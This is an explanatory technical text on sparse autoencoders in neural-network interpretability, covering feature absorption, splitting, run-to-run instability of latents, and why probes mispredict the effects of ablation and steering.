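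Researchers hope an SAE will learn one latent per feature because they assume that each of a model's activations is a sum of a few feature directions drawn from a very large set. If so, an SAE whose latents match those directions needs only a few active latents per token.

The penalty also discourages duplicate latents. Suppose ten neurons all output 1 for polite requests. Ten latents, one for each neuron, would add 10 to the penalty. A single latent that points equally along all ten neurons reconstructs them with an activation of √10, or about 3.16, so it adds less than a third as much. However, an SAE only merges neurons at its own site, so a feature that stays in the residual stream for three layers can still have a latent in each layer's SAE.

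### Why sparsity favours absorption

Suppose a model represents punctuation with a direction p, and adds a direction c for commas or s for full stops. All three have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The activations are p + c for a comma, p + s for a full stop and p for any other mark. Ideally, the SAE would have one latent for each direction, and both the punctuation latent and the comma latent would be active on commas.

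But the SAE can also tilt the comma latent towards p, so that it takes over a share δ of the punctuation signal on commas. The reconstruction stays perfect:

| Share taken over (δ) | Punctuation latent on a comma | Comma latent on a comma | Penalty per comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which decreases as δ rises to 1, where the punctuation latent is inactive on commas. This is feature absorption, and it happens for the same reason that the ten neurons merge, because one diagonal direction incurs a smaller penalty than several separate ones. Training a TopK SAE similarly favors absorption, because full absorption reduces the number of active latents on a comma from two to one, which frees a place for another latent that can lower the reconstruction error.

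The table adapts a construction by Chanin and colleagues. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that this construction shows only that absorption beats the ideal solution within this family of SAEs. It doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs features.

Absorption can mislead a researcher who ranks latents by their correlation with a label. Suppose latents are either on or off, and a dataset contains 100 ordinary words and 100 punctuation marks (40 commas, 40 full stops and 20 other marks). A latent that is active on every punctuation mark and no words has a correlation of 1 with the label "punctuation". If a comma latent and a full-stop latent fully absorb it, it is active on only the 20 other marks, and its correlation falls to 0.33. The comma and full-stop latents each have a correlation of 0.50, so both rank above it.

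Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" latent made the model much less able to name the word's first letter. Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and grew with the number of latents. Shi and colleagues note that these rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

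### Splitting, composite latents and hedging

If question marks, colons and all the other marks also had latents that absorbed the punctuation signal, the general punctuation latent would never be active. The SAE would then have split punctuation into latents for specific marks. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) use punctuation as an example of this splitting in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, and warn that the lost general category may be the one that matters to the model's behaviour.

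Splitting can happen even if there are no specific features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total loss (error plus penalty) than the best dictionary with two latents. Similarly, if the activations for commas vary slightly, an autoencoder could learn several comma latents, each covering part of the variation. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that a property with only two possible values was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts.

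A composite latent combines features when neither is a special case of the other. For example, commas occur both inside and outside quotations, so a latent for "comma inside a quotation" is a composite. One such latent with an activation of 1.41 can replace two with activations of 1, as in the table. Leask and colleagues looked for composites by training a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had only 2,304 latents, with about four active per direction, but it explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Many latents therefore share components, but Shi and colleagues caution that the experiment covered only the latents' directions, not when the latents are active.

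A narrow SAE has a different problem, called hedging. With fewer latents than features, it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features in one latent. Suppose an SAE has one latent, and half of the punctuation marks are commas and the rest are neither commas nor full stops. A latent along p gives an average squared error of 0.50. The best direction, ignoring the constants b_e and b_d, is 0.85 p + 0.53 c, which lowers the error to 0.19. The resulting punctuation latent responds too strongly to commas. Adding latents reduces hedging but makes splitting and absorption more likely.

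### Two runs, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether an SAE finds the same latents each time it is trained. They trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

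Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42 percent of the latents were shared, though this is still far more than chance would give, because the best match among 32,768 random directions in this 768-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the curve they fitted levels off above zero.

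In Pythia-160M, the fraction of latents shared between SAEs fell as the number of latents grew and as more latents could be active at once, but rose with longer training. Only 30 percent of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward part of Llama 3 8B. Leask and colleagues compared two smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2, with 3,072 latents each, and found that 94 percent of the latents in one had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one in the other. Their criterion was looser because it ignored the encoder. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs.

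Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. Latents that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average, but any single run missed some that were easy to interpret.

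### Penalising similar latents

Several recent methods change the training formula to prevent absorption. Jin and colleagues argue that the ordinary penalty fails because it treats each token separately, so nothing makes the SAE use the same latent for punctuation throughout. For each latent i, their method finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and adds the penalty

ρ² × (‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖).

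Here ρ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative, and ‖z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the whole batch of tokens. For a batch of 25 commas and 75 marks that are neither commas nor full stops, the toy example gives:

| Share taken over (δ) | Ordinary penalty | ‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖ | ρ² | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125.0 | 15.0 | 0 | 0 |
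| 0.5 | 115.5 | 14.6 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 110.4 | 15.7 | 0.5 | 7.9 |

As absorption increases, the ordinary penalty falls and the new one rises. Jin and colleagues attribute the benefit to the norms, whose sum rises with absorption beyond a certain point. In this example, however, the sum hardly changes, and nearly all of the increase in the new penalty comes from the similarity ρ².

Their measurements also suggest that penalising similarity accounts for much of the effect. They compared their method with an ordinary SAE, OrtSAE (which penalises similar directions without the norms) and a Matryoshka SAE (which trains nested groups of latents). The figures are averages over five runs on Gemma-2-2B. They again measured absorption on first letters. The reconstruction score is 1 if replacing the activations with the SAE's output leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

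| SAE | Absorption | Average cosine with the most similar latent | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |

Their method cut absorption by about two thirds without worsening reconstruction, but its confidence interval overlaps with OrtSAE's. The paper's text describes the method as the best on absorption, but its table shows a lower rate for the Matryoshka SAE, which had slightly worse reconstruction. The same was true on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, their method had the lowest absorption, although all the rates were below 0.01.

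Comparing all pairs of latents would take too long, so Jin and colleagues compare them in random blocks at every fifth training step, which slows training by only about a tenth. Doubling the weight of the penalty reduced absorption further but started to harm reconstruction. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features that happen to have similar directions.

### Nested and tree-structured dictionaries

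A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups and adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups. The smallest group has to reconstruct every token by itself. If it contains the punctuation latent but not the comma latent, its squared error on a comma is 1 when the punctuation latent is active and 2 when it isn't. Absorption therefore raises the smallest group's error. But that group is a narrow SAE, so training favors hedging in it.

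Martin-Linares and Ling wanted latents that also survive retraining. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B and estimated how much each latent in the smallest group affected the model's next-token predictions. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90 percent of the total effect, froze their encoder directions, reset everything else and trained again. They ran seven cycles, and 197 of about 65,000 latents were selected in both of the last two.

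New SAEs built around these 197 core latents matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, including absorption, but their automatic interpretability score dropped sharply when very few latents could be active. Finding the core took seven training runs. The core is stable partly because each cycle starts with the frozen directions of the last. In a control with random frozen directions, the SAEs nearly stopped using them during training, so the selected directions are useful. Showing that they are *the* features of the model would require running the whole procedure from several independent starting points and comparing the cores.

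*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each latent below the top level has a parent and is set to zero whenever that parent is inactive. If a punctuation latent is the parent of a comma latent, the comma latent can't replace it entirely, because switching off the parent would switch off the comma latent too. The parent could still become very weak on commas, so this rule alone doesn't rule out partial absorption. Cao and colleagues therefore also add up reconstruction errors level by level, much as a Matryoshka SAE does.

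On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better, but they had slightly more composite latents and more latents that were never active. Training moves inactive latents to parents that need more children, which reduces the number of inactive latents but doesn't eliminate them.

The study also shows that being active together is weak evidence of a hierarchy. A latent for times and days was faintly active whenever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. Cao and colleagues also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept, but some pairs in their own trees fail this test.

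These methods mainly address absorption and splitting, and fixing those problems would not necessarily make independent runs produce the same latents. Jin and colleagues' five runs had similar scores, but SAEs with similar scores can have different latents.

### An arbitrary basis or a useful one?

If 35 percent of latents appear in only one run out of nine, a list of latents partly reflects the random seed. The list also changes with the SAE's size, type and training time. Some features may not fit in a single latent. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that language models represent days of the week and months on circles. A single latent can't represent a circle, so an SAE covers it with many overlapping latents. These findings support the view that latents are one arbitrary basis among many. So does the earlier result that SAEs with frozen random directions score nearly as well as ordinary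 ones on common tests.

Two training runs can produce different latents that capture the same information. Suppose one SAE has latents along three perpendicular axes, and another has latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same space, but no cosine between them exceeds 0.67, so Paulo and Belrose's criterion would count none of the latents as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, similarly found that unstable latents in trained SAEs were concentrated in subspaces that reappeared between runs. The stable latents, which reappeared individually, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Calling the whole dictionary arbitrary is therefore too strong, but the word may fairly describe many of its rarer latents.

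Paulo and Belrose call the latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. SAEs are mainly useful for finding features that nobody thought to label. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and found some that responded to code vulnerabilities, deception and flattery. Shi and colleagues note that these were selected successes and that nobody had measured how reliably the latents detect such concepts.

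SAEs have done worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts that researchers can already name. In one comparison, difference-in-means directions and linear probes detected 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B better than single SAE latents did. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes under conditions that might favour them, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Probes on SAE latents beat logistic regression on the raw activations on some datasets but did worse on average. Neither comparison measures how well SAEs find concepts that nobody specified in advance.

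Both views can be right, because discovery doesn't require a unique set of latents. The latent for country names in court citations describes a regularity in the activations, even though the other SAE had no matching latent. But failing to find a latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature, since an SAE from another training run might have one. A researcher who finds an unexpected latent for politeness can treat it as a hypothesis, write contrast pairs to test it, and train a probe on them. The probe can also detect polite requests that the latent misses because of absorption.

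## Does the model use the units that the analysis finds?

A probe that detects politeness shows that information about politeness is decodable, meaning that it can be recovered from the model's activations. But the model uses that information only if changing it changes the output, which the probe doesn't test.

Suppose two units always have the same activation, and the output equals the activation of the second. The first unit then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. To find this out, the researcher has to change one unit and keep the other fixed.

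### Ablation, steering and gradients

Ablation sets a unit to its average or to zero, as in the earlier test of hallucination neurons. Steering adds a vector to the activations. Testing each unit requires another run of the model, so ablating the 131,072 latents of a large SAE one by one would take that many runs per prompt.

The gradient gives a faster estimate. It is the rate at which the output changes with each activation, and a single backward pass, the calculation also used in training, computes it for every activation. For example, if a latent has an activation of 4 and the log-probability of the answer rises by 0.05 per unit of activation, ablating the latent reduces its activation from 4 to 0, so the predicted change in log-probability is −4 × 0.05 = −0.2. The prediction is exact only if the rate stays constant between 4 and 0.

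Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, call the average of this prediction over prompts the intervention attribution:

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H).

H stands for the activations on one prompt, Δ(H) for the change the intervention makes to them, and F for the log-probability of the correct answer. The dot means multiplying each change by its gradient and adding up the products.

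### Why observed activations cannot determine the effect

Ordinary prompts show how the output behaves only for the combinations of activations that occur. Suppose a dataset has two prompts. On the first, two units both have an activation of 0 and the output is 0. On the second, both have an activation of 1 and the output is 1. Many rules fit these observations:

| Rule for the output | Output on the two prompts | Effect of raising only unit 1 by 0.1 |
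|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Average of both | 0 and 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |

Every correlation, difference in means and probe weight is the same under all four rules, so none of these statistics can determine the effect of the intervention.

Guo and colleagues prove this in general. Take any direction ζ that is perpendicular to all the differences between observed activations, and let x₁ be one of the observed activations. The function

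F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

has the same output as F on every observed prompt, because the added term is zero there. But its gradient differs by ζ, so the attribution changes by ū · ζ, where ū is the average change that the intervention makes. If any part of ū lies outside the directions in which the observed activations differ, some choice of ζ will produce any attribution at all, positive or negative. In the table, ζ = (4, −4) turns the first rule into the last. With ū = (0.1, 0), it adds 0.4 to the effect.

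The proof assumes that the researcher knows nothing about the model that would rule out the added term. Someone who has the model can compute the gradient, so the limit applies only to what can be learned from the statistics.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the component of a typical steering vector outside the observed directions had more than 99.9 percent of the vector's length. This was nearly inevitable because they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven. The differences between the activations in such a group span at most ten directions, while the activations at a single position have at least 768 coordinates.

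### Three reasons why a probe mispredicts the effect

A researcher can turn an association into a prediction by fitting a probe that predicts the output from a latent, then multiplying its slope by the average change that the intervention makes. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, ρ, and show that its gap from the attribution has exactly three parts:

ρ − α = s + c − e.

Each part has a simple example in which the other two are zero:

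| Part | Cause | Example | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual (s) | The output curves, so the slope between prompts differs from the slope at each prompt | The activation is −1 or 1, the output is its cube, and steering increases the activation | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable (c) | The unit varies together with others that the intervention leaves alone | Two units are always equal, the output is the second, and steering increases the first | 1 | 0 |
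| Edit-gradient covariance (e) | The size of the change and the model's sensitivity vary together | The activation is 0 or 2, the output is its square divided by 4, and ablation sets it to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The steering values are changes per unit of steering. In the last example, the real average effect of ablation is −0.5, because the output stays at 0 on one prompt and falls from 1 to 0 on the other. The probe happens to be right, but the gradient overstates the effect because ablation is a large change and the output doesn't respond linearly. Gradient estimates therefore also need to be checked against real interventions.

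The omitted-variable part is another form of the redundancy problem, and it also includes activations at other token positions. If a latent is active only at earlier positions, a probe that uses only the last position of a prompt predicts that ablating the latent will have no effect, even if the model depends heavily on it.

Pooling different kinds of prompts adds a further distortion, because their answers and lengths become confounders. Guo and colleagues therefore fitted slopes within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. They calculated that if they had pooled all the prompts of a task, differences between the groups would have accounted for a median of 63 to 82 percent of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. Such a coefficient would mostly describe which answers and lengths the latent is associated with, rather than how the output varies for a given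 answer.

### How well the two predictions did

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They had selected most of the latents beforehand with FDFI, an importance measure that allows for correlations between latents, and then the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which corrects for multiple tests.

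For steering at the last position, the median attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the probe's coefficient. Noise in the coefficients could also produce small ratios, but in 20,000 simulations of noise alone, the median ratio was never as low as the observed one in any of the four models.

They then steered along the ten latents per task with the largest coefficients. The probe typically overstated the real effect by a factor of 130 to 400, while the attribution matched it almost perfectly. That match mostly just confirms the calculation, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 percent. With steps five times a latent's highest activation, the real effect of steering along the FDFI-selected latents differed from the gradient estimate by more than half the estimate in 65 to 74 percent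 of cases.

Ablation is the harder test, because the researcher does not choose the size of the step. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below chance mainly because it used only the last position and so often predicted no change, which the study counted as wrong.

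Probes on activations averaged over the whole prompt almost never had this problem, but they still pointed the opposite way from the attribution in 16 to 54 percent of cases. The attribution was also typically only 6 to 30 percent as large as the change the probes predicted. These attributions are gradient estimates, not measurements from real ablations.

Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for example, Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first out of 39 raised this only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent changed the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both increases.

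Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results. They required a task on which latents chosen by attribution had a larger effect than latents chosen by FDFI, and only one combination of model and task qualified. The example therefore illustrates a mismatch but doesn't show how common mismatches are.

In a broader comparison across 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and ablated them on others. Sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. They also had a larger average effect than the FDFI sets in 23, but the confidence interval for the average difference between attribution and FDFI included zero. Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after their main results, and the test favors attribution because attribution selects for the same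 kind of effect that the test measures. A large effect on the answer's probability is also not always the goal of an intervention.

### When removing one pathway changes nothing

Redundancy also complicates interventions when several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and illustrates it with a network that has two pathways.

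Suppose the input X is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. A common way to test an explanation is to keep the units it includes and ablate the rest. Keeping only A gives the right output for both inputs, and so does keeping only B. Preferring the smallest explanation does not help choose between them, because each has one unit and the two units are interchangeable.

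Ablating one unit at a time is misleading in another way. When X = 1, removing either A or B alone leaves Y at 1 because the other unit keeps it there. A researcher might conclude that neither unit matters, although removing both changes the output to 0. In language models, researchers call a similar kind of compensation the "hydra effect".

Setting single units to chosen values and comparing the result with what each explanation predicts does separate them:

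| Input | Intervention | Actual output | Predicted by "A alone" | Predicted by "B alone" | Predicted by "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only "A or B" is right in every row. The last two rows also show that each unit can produce the output by itself, which ablation alone could not show.

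Gradient-based estimates have the same problem. For activations of 0 and 1, we can write the same network as Y = A + B − A × B. The gradient for A is 1 − B and the gradient for B is 1 − A, and both are zero when X = 1. The estimated effect of removing both units is therefore zero, but removing them actually changes Y by −1.

A real network has too many units to test in every combination, and its redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that researchers do not know in advance which interventions would separate these pathways. In practice, researchers can ablate groups of related units as well as single ones.

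### What should an ablation be compared with?

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) give a careful example from physics in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. The IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice records flashes of light from neutrinos. A transformer called PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses these numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries.

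The researchers divided a million simulated events into five separate sets. They used 75 percent to train the SAE, 10 percent to check its reconstructions, 7 percent to find candidate latents, 6 percent to confirm them and 2 percent for interventions. They therefore measured a latent's effect with events they had not used to select it.

Latent 640 responds to bright events with little noise. On new data, it ranked such an event above a dim, noisy one 91 percent of the time. The figure was 79 percent in the strictest comparison, which matched the events on properties such as the number of light pulses. Yet ablating the latent increased the direction head's average error by only 0.034 degrees. Replacing the entire summary with its average moved the estimated direction by 56 degrees.

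Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared such an effect with a null model, the effects of ablating 20 other latents that were active about as often. Random latents without this matching would make a weak comparison, because many are active on far fewer events than latent 640, which is active on 14 percent, and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. Ablating the matched latents increased the error by 0.024 degrees, so latent 640 had no notable effect of its own. They counted an effect as causal only if it exceeded a minimum size fixed in advance and was at least two standard deviations above the average of its controls.

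Two latents that are active equally often can still change the activations by different amounts when a researcher removes them, so matching latents by activity does not control for the size of that change. Guo and colleagues therefore also divided each effect by the size of the change when they compared sets. Attribution sets still had larger effects than correlation sets in all four models.

Redundancy could have hidden the effect of latent 640, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also removed all 194 latents whose average activation fell steadily as noise increased. The error still hardly changed, whereas removing a typical matched set of 194 latents increased it by more than 7 degrees. They repeated the test with three more SAEs and found no effect in two of them. In the third, the error changed by about 10 degrees. They attribute this to a removed latent that was needed for the SAE's reconstructions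 in general.

A large ablation effect can also mislead. Latent 973 tends to be more active in brighter events, but it barely distinguishes individual bright events from dim ones. Setting it to zero increased the error by 15 degrees on bright events with little noise, and raising it above its natural value also increased the error. If the direction head used this latent as a measure of brightness, moving it in opposite directions should have opposite effects on the estimate. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude instead that the latent supports a well-formed summary, which any large change disrupts. If they had tested a single ablation rather than several values, the result would have looked like evidence that the direction head uses brightness.

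They then trained a second small network, the uncertainty head, on the same summaries to predict the size of the direction error. This network did depend on latent 640. Ablating the latent multiplied the predicted error by about 1.36, far more than the controls did, and ablating the equivalent latents in the other three SAEs also had clear effects. Removing the whole group of 194 multiplied the predicted error by about 2.2, so ablating one latent had understated the network's reliance on this information. The researchers had expected the network to depend on brightness and noise, and they treat the result as a check that their method can detect such a dependence.

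The two networks received identical summaries, so whether information is used depends on which part of the system a researcher tests. An unused latent may still matter for another task.

### What an average effect can hide

An average over inputs can hide large effects that cancel out. If ablating a unit raises the log-probability of the answer by 0.2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the unit affects the log-probability on every prompt.

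Conversely, a few inputs can produce an effect that seems general. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues calculated the direction head's gradient for each event and looked for the direction in the summary to which the head was most sensitive overall. One direction accounted for 98 percent of the total sensitivity, but its share of each event's own sensitivity had a median of 0 percent and a mean of 15 percent.

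This is possible because the total adds up squared sensitivities, so the most responsive events dominate it. Suppose 10 of 100 events have a squared sensitivity of 50 along one direction, and the other 90 have 0.1 each along other directions. The first direction accounts for 500 of the total 509, or 98 percent, but for none of the sensitivity in 90 of the events. In most events in the real data, the direction head hardly responded to small changes.

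Calling that direction the mechanism of the direction head would therefore be wrong for most of that head's estimates. For the uncertainty head, the leading direction accounted for 78 percent of the total and 77 percent in the median event, so the overall figure describes a typical event.
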